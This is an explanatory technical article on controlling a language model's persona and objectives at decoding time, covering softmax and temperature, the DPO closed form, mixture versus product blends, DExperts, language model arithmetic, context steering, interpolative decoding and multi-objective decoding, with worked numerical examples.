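# Blending personas and objectives in language model text at decoding time

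## How a language model chooses words, and where its character can be controlled

Methods for blending personas at decoding time adjust the character of a language model's text while the model is producing it. For example, a student might upload a weak essay and ask for comments that are both warm and blunt. Decoding-time blending uses one source of word probabilities for warmth and another for bluntness, and combines them with numerical weights before the model chooses each word. An anxious first-year might get 0.7 warmth and 0.3 bluntness, and a doctoral candidate a week from the deadline might get the reverse. The developer can switch between these mixes by changing the weights, without retraining a model. A developer could instead train a new model on comments of that kind, or write "be warm but blunt" in the instructions, but the instructions might not produce the right proportions.

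### From scores to words

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while the German word *Trägheit* (inertia) splits into three tokens. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into the next-token distribution by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

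Suppose the reply to the student has reached "Your argument is", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The temperature τ in the table divides every logit before the softmax.

| Token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promising | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| unfinished | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| wrong | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 18.6% |

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all three doesn't change the percentages. At τ = 1, raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against every other token by *e*, about 2.7. If a source of bluntness added 2 to the logit of "wrong", its probability would rise from 9% to 42%, level with "promising".

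Decoding is the procedure that turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "promising" at any temperature. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at τ = 1 about one reply in eleven would continue with "wrong". The chosen token joins the context for the next prediction, so one early draw can affect everything after it. Jurafsky and Martin criticize greedy text as generic and often repetitive. They also note that plain sampling produces strange sentences, because the odd tokens in the long tail of the vocabulary are individually improbable but collectively drawn often. The common compromise is to sample at a temperature below 1.

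*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both greedy choice and softmax sampling from one problem, which balances the expected score of the next token against a regularising term. If that term is entropy (the spread of the distribution) with weight τ, the best distribution is the softmax at temperature τ, and greedy choice is the limit as τ falls to zero. Preference training, discussed below, solves a problem of nearly the same form.

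### Four places to intervene

The prompt is the easiest place to set a character, since it requires only the ability to send text. A developer describes the persona in a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes whatever the user writes. This leaves the parameters, the numbers that the network learned in training, unchanged. However, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that prompts give no precise control over how much each quality counts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *BIG5-CHAT* that prompted personalities are often superficial and can become caricatures. They also object to the common practice of prompting with lines such as "You are the life of the party", which researchers often take from the same questionnaires they later use to test the result.

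Training changes the model's parameters, so it requires access to them, along with example texts or human preferences and computing time. The resulting model has one fixed balance of objectives. Training is reasonable for a single house style, but as Shi and colleagues point out, there are usually fewer than five objectives and unlimited ways to weight them, so a separate training run for every user's preference is impractical.

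Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes at each layer between the prompt and the logits. Activation steering changes them during generation, so the developer needs access to the model's inner layers. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations from replies that express a trait, subtracts the average from replies that suppress it, and adds the resulting vector, multiplied by a coefficient, at one layer. In ratings by GPT-4.1-mini, "outgoing" scored 45.4 out of 100 without steering, 85.0 at a coefficient of 1 and 97.7 at 2. "Self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at a coefficient of 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training. *Persona Dosing* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network that moves the activation along a path. A description of the trait sets the direction, and the travel time sets the strength.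 Each base model needs its own network.

Control at decoding acts on the model's output, so it requires the logits or probabilities from every source at every step. The sources must also share a tokenizer so that each entry refers to the same token. This kind of control can't be used with a service that returns only finished text, but it doesn't require access to the inner layers, and *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic. Li and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on Facebook posts whose authors had known trait scores, then added a multiple of a copy's logits to the base model's. When the multiple is zero, the text comes from the base model alone. Other systems average the probabilities (a mixture) or multiply them (a product blend).

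Controlling character at decoding time usually still depends on a prompt or a round of training to supply the signal for warmth or bluntness. Running several models for each token also uses extra memory, a drawback that Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Personas, traits and objectives

A persona is a described character, such as a gruff but kindly supervisor, and usually combines several traits. A trait is one dimension of personality, such as extraversion. An objective is a quality to maximise, such as helpfulness, that a reward function normally scores.

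The same mechanism can serve both traits and objectives, so they are easy to confuse. A trait has a requested level that the system should match. If the student asked for mild bluntness, a harsh reply is a failure. For an objective, a higher score is better by definition. Warmth can be either, depending on whether the judge compares its score with a target or adds it to a total.

Most academic work on personality uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, each measured on a continuous scale. These traits show in ordinary language, which helps anyone trying to produce them in text. Li and colleagues, drawing on Yarkoni's 2010 work, link extraversion with social and positive-emotion words, agreeableness with communal and affectionate words, and neuroticism with frequent negative emotion. *The development and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese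 Big Five Personality Inventory-15* reports that the five factors have been found across many cultures and correlate with outcomes such as academic performance and depression, but notes that they do not cover every word people use for character. Bluntness, for example, has no scale of its own and would presumably fall mostly under low agreeableness.

The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or letters, such as INTJ or ESFP. It is based on Carl Jung's typology, which psychological science discarded long ago, as *The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* recounts. Each letter splits a continuous trait in two, so results are unstable for people near the middle. In one experiment cited in *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, only 47% of participants received the same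 full type after five weeks. According to the summary in *The Correlation between the MBTI-Based Personality Analysis of Anime Characters*, McCrae and Costa found in 1989 that the letters overlap with four of the Big Five traits: E with extraversion, N with openness, F with agreeableness and J with conscientiousness. No letter corresponded to neuroticism, so an MBTI type can't specify how calm or anxious a persona should be.

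Several blending experiments still use MBTI, probably because people label themselves by type online, which provides labeled text, and because the sixteen familiar types make ready-made personas. The instability of people's test results is a limited problem when an experiment tests whether text matches a requested description. It is a bigger problem for any claim that the system has reproduced a personality, because the model may have learned only the verbal habits of people who call themselves INTJ, for example.

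### Training towards a preference

Training an expert model for warmth or bluntness follows a fairly standard sequence, starting with pretraining on large bodies of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on example prompts and replies, adjusting the parameters at each position to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Li and colleagues made their trait experts this way.

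People often find it easier to compare replies than to write good ones, and preference training relies on this. Labellers see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking reply 1 over reply 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being picked, and if they differ by 1, the higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance.

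The language model then trains for high reward under a restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y a whole reply, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, which is the same model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over replies generated by π. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π favours replies that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and could leave it producing only a few high-scoring replies.

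This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines. Put both terms under one average and divide by −β, so that maximising becomes minimising. What remains is the average of log π(y|x) − log [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]. The quantity in square brackets does not sum to one over all replies, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), which only adds a constant to the expression. The rest is now itself a KL divergence, between π and the normalised quantity, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide. Hence

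π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The tuned model takes the reference model's probability for each reply and scales it up or down according to the reply's reward. The following example applies this to the student's essay, with three possible replies and a reward for bluntness.

| Reply | Reference | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
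| mixed | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| blunt | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

The coefficient β acts much like temperature in the softmax, except that the starting distribution is the reference model's rather than a uniform one. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly for real text, because it is a sum over every possible reply.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

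The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when replies are compared. In the table at β = 1, the log of the density ratio is 1.23 for the blunt reply and −0.77 for the gentle one. The difference is 2, which equals the difference in reward. Someone with the tuned model and the reference can therefore work out which replies the training favoured, and by how much, without ever seeing the reward model. The log ratio of a whole reply is also the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so this hidden reward can be computed token by token as the model writes.

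Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same identity for training. It puts the log ratio in place of *r* in the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels, and adjusts the model until the preferred reply in each pair has the higher log ratio. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The recovery is exact only for a perfectly trained model. Lambert describes a known defect of DPO, in which training often lowers the probability of both replies in a pair, the rejected one more steeply. The preferred reply still gains relative to the rejected one, but the lost probability goes to other text, possibly text that no labeller compared. A high density ratio for that text may not reflect anyone's preference. A model from supervised fine-tuning also has a density ratio that can be read algebraically as a reward, but only experiments can show whether it rewards the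 intended trait.

### Weights and the Pareto frontier

To combine several objectives, Shi and colleagues represent a person's priorities as non-negative weights that sum to one, and look for text that maximises the weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose judges rate four versions of the student's reply out of ten, first for warmth and then for bluntness: gentle (9, 2), balanced (7, 6), harsh (3, 9) and muddled (6, 5). The muddled version scores lower than the balanced one on both qualities, so nobody who cares only about these two has a reason to pick it. Among the other three, any version that scores higher on one quality scores lower on the other, and together they form the Pareto frontier. Equal weights select the balanced version, which scores 6.5 against 6 for harsh and 5.5 for gentle. A weight of 0.8 on warmth selects the gentle one.

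Weighted sums cannot select every point on a frontier. For example, a fifth version rated (5, 7) would belong on the frontier because no other version beats it on both qualities. But no weighted sum would select it, because the harsh version scores higher whenever the weight on warmth is below one half, and the balanced version scores higher whenever that weight is above one third.

Researchers trace a frontier by varying the weights. Shi and colleagues did this in steps of 0.1 on a summarisation task with LLaMA2-7B models, and scored the output at each step with off-the-shelf reward models. A curve that lies further out is better on those scores. They warn that higher rewards alone do not prove that a method is better, since a system can over-optimise for the reward models, so they print sample replies beside the curves.

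## Averaging and multiplying next-token distributions

The same weights can produce blends that read differently, depending on whether a developer averages the sources' probabilities or multiplies them. Suppose the student now asks whether the essay is ready to hand in. Persona A is a kindly supervisor, persona B is a curt one, and the first token of the reply can be one of only four.

The mixture takes a weighted arithmetic average of the two distributions:

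P(x) = w_A · P_A(x) + w_B · P_B(x)

The product blend raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they sum to one:

P(x) = P_A(x)^w_A · P_B(x)^w_B / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. Because it covers single tokens rather than whole replies, a program can compute it at every step, unlike the Z(x) of preference training. Most programs compute the product in logarithms, as a weighted sum of logits followed by the softmax.

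| Token | Persona A | Persona B | Mixture, equal weights | Product blend, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 14.2% |
| No | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 14.2% |
| Sure | 9% | 9% | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| Well | 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 55.1% |

For "Sorry", the product is √(0.60 × 0.01), or about 0.077, and for "Well" it is √(0.30 × 0.30), or 0.30. The four products add up to 0.545, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

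The mixture opens with "Sorry" or "No" 61% of the time, so a series of replies alternates between two voices. The product blend opens with "Well" more than half the time, because both personas give that word a fair probability. If either persona gives a word a probability near zero, that almost rules the word out of the product blend. With weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the mixture begins with "No" in 18.7% of replies, compared with 5.7% for the product blend.

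Multiplying the distributions raises "Sure" to 16.5%, above "Sorry" and "No", although each persona alone would use it only 9% of the time. Both supervisors think the essay isn't ready and differ only in how they would say so, yet the product makes the student more likely to hear that it is ready. Multiplication combines only the probabilities of words, so it can lose an opinion that both personas share.

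### A population of speakers or one speaker

The mixture is the right target for imitating a population. If half of a department's supervisors talk like A and half like B, then 30.5% of replies should begin with "Sorry". The product blend would begin most replies with "Well", though only 30% of the supervisors' replies do.

However, a mixture with fixed weights matches the population only for the first word. Once a reply begins with "Sorry", it almost certainly comes from a kindly supervisor. By Bayes' rule, the weight on A should rise from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01), or about 98%. A program that returns to equal weights for the next word can start a sentence as one persona and finish it as the other. To imitate the population exactly, it has to update the weights after every token or, more simply, draw one persona at the start of each reply and keep it.

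The product blend suits a single supervisor who is both kind and curt better than the mixture does, because every word must be plausible for both traits. It rescales the probabilities at each token, so the result differs from multiplying the probabilities of whole replies. A word that suits both personas now may also lead to a sentence that they would likely continue differently. If the vocabulary held only "Sorry" and "No", the product would choose each with 50% probability, just like the mixture, because neither word would suit both personas.

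### Weights above one and below zero

Weights between zero and one keep a product blend somewhere between its sources. A developer who wants a supervisor kinder than persona A has to go past A, and can do so by adding the difference between the two sources to A's log probabilities:

log P_A + λ · (log P_A − log P_B) = (1 + λ) · log P_A − λ · log P_B

This is the contrastive form. What A and B share, such as grammar and topic, largely cancels in the difference, leaving the contrast in tone. For λ between −1 and 0, both weights are positive and sum to one, so the formula is the ordinary product blend. Above 0, A's weight exceeds one and B's falls below zero. At λ = 0.5, "Sorry" rises from 60% to 92.2% and "No" falls from 1% to 0.03%. The mixture cannot use these weights, 1.5 and −0.5, because they would give "No" a probability of −0.285.

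The sum of the weights also affects the blend. Giving each persona a weight of one instead of one half raises the probability of "Well" from 55.1% to 81.7%. This has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a blend whose weights sum to more than one can seem more decisive without expressing either trait more strongly.

Negative weights can also favor a token that is very unlikely under both distributions, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, however small they are. If A gives a fifth token one chance in a thousand and B gives it one in a million, the blend picks it 0.6% of the time at λ = 0.5 but almost a third of the time at λ = 2. The section on trait fidelity and fluency further discusses the damage that large weights do.

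### DExperts

The contrastive form goes back to Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, who built on Geoffrey Hinton's earlier work on products of experts. Their method combines three models. The base model supplies logits z. An expert, fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, supplies z⁺, and an anti-expert, fine-tuned on text with the unwanted attribute, supplies z⁻. The next-token distribution is

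softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as multiplying the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. The coefficient α sets the strength. The ratio resembles the density ratio from preference training, and the next section derives product blends from rewards along those lines.

Liu and colleagues first use nucleus sampling to cut the vocabulary to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the base model's probability. The experts then reorder only the tokens in that set, so even a huge ratio can't bring back a token that the base model had ruled out.

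In their first experiment, they tried to keep GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that human annotators had marked toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million non-toxic comments from the same collection. Because both models had learned to write online comments, subtracting one from the other mostly canceled the comment style and left the difference in toxicity. For the test, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, to check whether at least one of the 25 was toxic. They also used a larger GPT-2 model to measure perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, according to that model. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and researchers use it as a rough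 measure of fluency.

| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi, an earlier decoding method | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts with an anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts with both, α = 2 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The non-toxic expert reduced toxicity little on its own, and most of the reduction came from the contrast between the two tuned models. Perplexity was about a quarter higher than with plain GPT-2. In a separate comparison on 120 prompts, crowdworkers rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2 and chose it as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they chose GPT-2. DExperts matched GeDi after only three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments.

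The second experiment steered sentiment, with experts tuned on a few thousand positive and negative movie reviews. On neutral prompts, α = 3.2 raised the share of positive continuations from 50.0% to 94.5%, but also raised perplexity from 29.3 to 45.8. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the share rose from 0% to 36.4%. The positive expert alone reached 43.8% on those prompts, but with a perplexity of 64.3, because it made nearly every continuation about movies. The classifier that scored sentiment was trained on the same collection of reviews as the experts, which may have inflated the method's scores. But human raters also chose DExperts over four of the five alternatives in 62% to 78% of comparisons when the aim was to turn positive prompts negative.

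These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a small model that completed text rather than following instructions, and they cover passages only about a sentence long.

### What the product blend optimises

DExperts justified its formula mainly by intuition and results. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derived the general rule from an optimisation problem. They looked for the distribution P with the smallest weighted total of KL divergences from the sources:

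minimise: λ₁ · KL(P ‖ Q₁) + … + λₙ · KL(P ‖ Qₙ)

As in the derivation of the tuned model in preference training, the terms combine into a single KL divergence, here between P and the rescaled product of the sources, each raised to the power of its weight divided by the total weight. The best P is therefore that product. The proof requires all sources to cover the same tokens and give each token a probability above zero. Individual weights may be negative, but their sum must be positive, because a negative sum would turn the problem into maximising a divergence, which has no sensible solution.

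The mixture minimizes the average divergence when the order is reversed to KL(Q_i ‖ P). KL(P ‖ Q_i) penalizes P for giving probability to words that are very unlikely under a source, while KL(Q_i ‖ P) penalizes P for giving too little probability to words that are likely under a source. In the supervisor example, the average KL(P ‖ Q_i) is 0.61 for the product and 0.84 for the mixture, and the average KL(Q_i ‖ P) is 0.60 for the product and 0.37 for the mixture. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on which error matters more.

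Dekoninck and colleagues write blends as sums. If M is the plain model and M_formal is the same model prompted to be formal, the blend 2M_formal − M makes the text more formal than the prompt alone does. With only the formal prompt, Llama-2-Chat-13b answered a request about pandas with "Certainly!" With the blend, it wrote "Certainly, user" and included the Latin name of the giant panda.

They also added two operators that are not weighted sums. For each token, the union takes the larger of two probabilities and the intersection takes the smaller, and the results are then rescaled. For the two supervisors, the union gives "Sorry" and "No" 37.7% each and "Well" 18.9%, which exaggerates the mixture. The intersection gives "Well" 73.2%, which exaggerates the product. In one demonstration, they asked Llama-2-Chat-13b to play someone both human and alien and say what a UFO is. A single prompt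 produced only an alien and the sum of two prompts produced mostly a human, but the union produced an alien unconvincingly posing as a human.

The union also makes subtraction more selective. The formula M − 0.96 · union(M_toxic, M) leaves alone every token that a toxic prompt does not make more likely. It reduces the others sharply because the rule divides by the total weight, which is only 0.04. If the toxic prompt makes a token 10% more likely, the blend cuts that token's probability by about nine-tenths before rescaling. In replies by Llama-2-13b to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.288 to 0.201 with the union and to 0.208 with plain subtraction, M − 0.6M_toxic. GPT-4 preferred the union's reply in 40% of comparisons and plain subtraction's in 38%, which is close to a tie, but the gap was wider on two other models. Perplexity fell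 from 13.5 for the unsteered model to 11.1 with the union. However, perplexity was measured with the unsteered model, so the drop may only mean that the replies stuck to that model's most predictable wording.

In a further experiment, closer to persona blending, the researchers gave Llama-2-13b-Chat 1,000 ordinary tasks and combined prompts for qualities such as happiness, simplicity and formality, varying one weight at a time. As measured by off-the-shelf classifiers, most qualities grew almost linearly with their share of the total weight. The highest perplexity in any blend was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst single prompt. The "sports" quality, which they had set up with a counterweight, hardly changed until its relative weight passed one, then became stronger than the prompt alone could make it.

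### Using one model as its own contrast

DExperts needs two extra tuned models, but a prompted model can supply the contrast without training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given a description, divided by its probability without the description, is proportional to the probability that the description fits the text. Earlier methods trained a separate classifier to estimate how well the description fits. Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez and colleagues brought to language models in 2023, instead runs the same model with and without the description and compares the results. It usually starts from the unprompted logits and adds γ times the difference between the prompted and unprompted logits, so γ = 1 is ordinary prompting and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Dekoninck and colleagues write the method more loosely as M + λM_a, where M_a is the prompted model. Taken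 literally with a positive λ, that formula would only produce a blend between the unprompted and prompted models.

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applies the same contrast to facts about the user. Its formula takes the logits with context and adds λ times their difference from the logits without context, so λ = −1 ignores the context, λ = 0 is an ordinary prompt and λ = 1 corresponds to γ = 2. The paper's probabilistic version has the exponent λ where the logit version implies 1 + λ, and its extension to several contexts starts from the logits without context, so the same value of λ can have different effects in different formulas.

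He and colleagues told Llama-2-7b-Chat which film genre a user liked and asked it about an unrelated film. Fifteen participants rated 70 replies for personalisation on a scale of one to five, without knowing λ, which ranged from −1 to 3. The ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67). At the strongest setting, the model described *Blade Runner 2049* to someone who enjoys comedies in terms of its humour and Jared Leto's over-the-top delivery. A viewer who trusted this more personal description might be disappointed by the film.

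Amplification also exaggerates the model's associations with the context. When the context described the user as "a black person interested in science", the model at λ = 3 explained Newton's second law using the example of a police officer running to stop the reader. At low values of λ, its explanations for black and white users were similar. A persona prompt could introduce similar stereotypes, and a weight above one would strengthen them.

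Giving context less weight sometimes works better than using it at full strength. In one test, the model saw 24 of a person's old tweets and had to paraphrase a sentence in that person's style. Setting λ to −0.5 gave a word-overlap score of 0.42, compared with 0.39 with the tweets at full strength and 0.40 without them. He et al. attribute this to irrelevant material in the tweets. The differences are small, but they show that a setting between no prompt and a full prompt can be useful.

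The method extends to several contexts by giving each one its own difference and its own λ. When "I am hungry" and "I am feeling adventurous" both had λ = 1, Llama-2's recommendations for Tokyo were mostly about food. Contexts with equal weights can have unequal influence because one may shift the logits much further than another.

Pushing away from a description does not reliably produce its opposite. With the context "I am weak in STEM" and λ = −3, the model gave a standard textbook account of Newton's law rather than one for an expert. He et al. suggest that a sentence has many opposites and that the negative direction averages them. Liu et al. had earlier found a similar effect with sentiment: with only a negative anti-expert, 4.4% of continuations of negative prompts turned positive, compared with 36.4% when a positive expert was added. A developer who wants to steer text along a trait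 therefore needs a prompt or model for each end of it.

### Interpolative Decoding

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) built on that idea in *Interpolative Decoding*, using a single model and a pair of opposed prompts. They wanted to use language models in place of people in behavioural experiments. It was easy to describe a very honest or very dishonest person, but most people fall somewhere between, and writing a new prompt for every degree of honesty would be slow and hard to replicate. Their method uses one prompt for each end of a trait and adjusts the coefficient λ to set the degree. Unlike BIG5-CHAT, it needs no fine-tuning.

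They compared two rules. The mixture is λ · P_A + (1 − λ) · P_B. The contrastive rule, as they print it, is softmax(P_A + λ · (P_A − P_B)). Applying softmax to probabilities would make the result almost uniform wherever the two prompts agree, because even a token with probability 1 would get only *e* times the weight of each of the many thousands of tokens with probability 0. They presumably used logits or log probabilities instead. Still, some of their experiments take λ as high as 30, while He and colleagues saw garbled text beyond about 4, so the strengths in the two papers may not be comparable.

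#### The Big Five test

The first test used a Big Five questionnaire, in which each trait has six facets. Yeh and colleagues described a low, middle or high level of a trait in the prompt, added sample answers for three facets, and had the model answer the questions on the other three. They repeated this for all 20 ways of splitting the facets. The rank correlations between requested and observed scores ranged from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness and extraversion.

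They then blended the trait prompt with an irrelevant control prompt, such as one about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Under both rules, observed scores matched requested scores more closely as λ moved towards the trait prompt. The change was gradual with the contrastive rule, while the mixture tended to jump between extremes, so they used the contrastive rule for most of the later work.

This is what we would expect from the supervisor example. A model often answers a questionnaire item with a single token that has nearly all the probability. If one prompt strongly favours "agree" and the other "disagree", sampling from a mixture mostly gives one of those two answers, and greedy decoding switches between them at a single value of λ. A product can instead raise the probability of the middle option, provided both prompts give it some probability.

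The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The mixture was tested with λ from 0 to 1, and the contrastive rule with λ from −10 to 0. In the contrastive formula, λ = −1 already gives the control prompt alone, so only values between −1 and 0, a tenth of the range, produce an ordinary blend. The rest push beyond the control prompt. Some of the smoothness could come from this wider range. Because the experiment used a control prompt, it also tested fading a trait in and out rather than moving the model from introverted to extraverted.

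#### Economic games

In the dictator game, a player divides $100 with an anonymous coworker, who has no say. Yeh and colleagues used opposed prompts for three traits from HEXACO, a personality model similar to the Big Five but with a sixth factor, honesty-humility. They varied λ from −30 to 30 in steps of 10 and shuffled the sentences of the prompts for variation.

| Trait | Correlation of λ with the amount given away | Rank correlation |
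|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Emotionality | −0.03 | −0.08 |

Studies of human players find the same order. Emotionality had no effect, which is reassuring because it means that turning up a trait does not always make the model generous. But the honesty prompt included an instruction never to take advantage of others, which is close to telling the model how to play. The result shows that λ controls how strongly a described disposition affects the model's decision. It is weaker evidence that the model has reproduced the psychology behind the human result.

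Another experiment used *Pandemic*, a cooperative board game in which players travel between cities to stop outbreaks of disease. One prompt told the model to focus on its partner, and the other told it to focus on the tactical situation. The partner recommended a different city from the one recommended in a threat report. As λ shifted weight towards the tactical prompt, the model followed its partner less often, with a correlation of −0.82 over eight settings. Its stated reasons also included fewer words such as "together" and more mentions of the threatened city.

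#### Matching individual players

If λ changes a model's behaviour, it might be possible to infer λ from that behaviour. He et al. had already used their formula in reverse to find the λ or the context that makes an existing text most probable. Given two possible meanings for hateful tweets about black people, this method identified the right one 82% of the time, against 50% when they asked the model directly. For tweets about Muslims, the method was right 60.5% of the time, against 62% for asking directly.

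Yeh and colleagues call their version twinning. They record what a person saw and did, then search for the λ that gives those actions the highest total probability. If that total has a single peak, a golden-section search can find it by repeatedly narrowing the range. With several traits there may be many peaks, and each value of λ tried requires rerunning the model on the whole record. To save time, they trained a small network to estimate λ from the trait descriptions and the model's responses in three economic games. Its mean squared error was 2.96 for honesty-humility, 2.19 for agreeableness and 1.28 for emotionality. λ ranged from −10 to 2, and always guessing the middle would give an error of about 13 if the values were evenly spread. The network did best on emotionality, which had no effect on generosity in the dictator game, so it may have relied more on the wording of the responses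 than on the decisions. It was trained only on the language model's output, with no data from people.

The test of predicting real players' moves used 25 turns from five games of *Pandemic* and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. A planning program proposed three or five sets of moves, the language model compared them in pairs, and its choices gave a probability for each set. The order of the options affected the model's choice in close to half the cases. The score was the perplexity of the human's actual moves, where lower is better, and the baseline was the tactical prompt without blending.

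| Model and number of options | Baseline | Best blend shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, three options | 3.95 | 3.92 (contrastive, λ = −5) |
| Gemma 3 12B, five options | 5.00 | 4.84 (contrastive, λ = 1) |
| Gemma 3 4B, three options | 3.67 | 3.97 (contrastive, λ = 1) |
| Gemma 3 4B, five options | 5.31 | 4.93 (mixture, λ = 1) |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding in favour of tactical information was best in most configurations, but in their figures it was best in only one of the four. The gains are also tiny. Spreading the probability evenly over five options would give a perplexity of 5 whenever the human's move was among them. A mixture at λ = 1 should be the same as the baseline, which is the tactical prompt alone, yet for the 12B model with five options the mixture scored 15.79 and the baseline 5.00. Given discrepancies of that size, an improvement of 0.16 is very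 weak evidence of a real gain. The experiment was meant only to show that such a search is possible in principle, and it is not evidence that a few values of λ can capture a person.

### Technical conditions and cost

The distributions being combined must share a tokenizer, which is automatic when they come from one model under several prompts. Separate models usually share a tokenizer only if they come from the same family, as with the small and large versions of GPT-2 in DExperts.

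A partial list of probabilities can sometimes stand in for the full distribution. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, they could adjust only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, but the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. This worked because the base model's candidates included harmless ones. A partial list would be less useful for an unusual persona whose favourite words fall outside it. Cutting each source's list separately is riskier, because a token missing from one list has a probability of zero there. This makes the token's combined probability zero in a product, or undefined if that source has a negative weight.

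Each model or prompt in the blend needs its own forward pass, meaning one run of the network, for every token. Context Steering takes about twice the computation of ordinary generation. On one graphics card, DExperts took 0.19 to 0.33 seconds per continuation, depending on the size of the experts, while GPT-2 alone took 0.09 seconds. Blending prompts on one model requires only one set of parameters in memory.

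Dekoninck and colleagues reduced this computation with speculative sampling. One source drafts a few tokens, and the others check the draft in a single pass, accepting or replacing each token so that the final text follows the full blend exactly. For a blend of four prompted versions of Llama-2-13b-Chat, this cut the number of model runs per token from 4 to 1.44, and the time per token from 97 to 46 milliseconds. The speedup depends on how closely the draft matches the blend. If persona A drafted the first word of the supervisor's reply and the product blend checked it, the check would accept about 54% of drafts. Stronger steering moves the blend further from any one source, so the program rejects more drafts and runs more slowly.

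## Combining models trained for different objectives

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model, one with a reward for warmth and the other with a reward for bluntness, both with the KL penalty from preference training. A student then asks for comments weighted 0.7 toward warmth and 0.3 toward bluntness. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding (MOD) takes the product blend of the two experts, with 0.7 and 0.3 as the exponents, so the developer doesn't have to train a third model. Under certain conditions, this blend is the same model that training on the weighted reward would have produced.

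At each step, the program adds up the experts' weighted logits and picks the token with the highest total. Every expert then continues from that token, even those that gave it a low probability. Decoding requires no reward model, and the standard version doesn't run the reference model either.

### From weighted rewards to a product

An expert that has trained perfectly on reward r_i has the closed form derived earlier:

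π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x)

Raise each expert to the power of its weight and multiply:

π_1^w₁ · … · π_n^wₙ = π_ref^(w₁ + … + wₙ) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β) / (Z_1^w₁ · … · Z_n^wₙ)

If the weights sum to one, the reference model's exponent is one. The Z terms do not depend on the reply, so normalizing the product cancels them. The result is the closed form for a single model trained on the weighted reward, with the same reference model and β.

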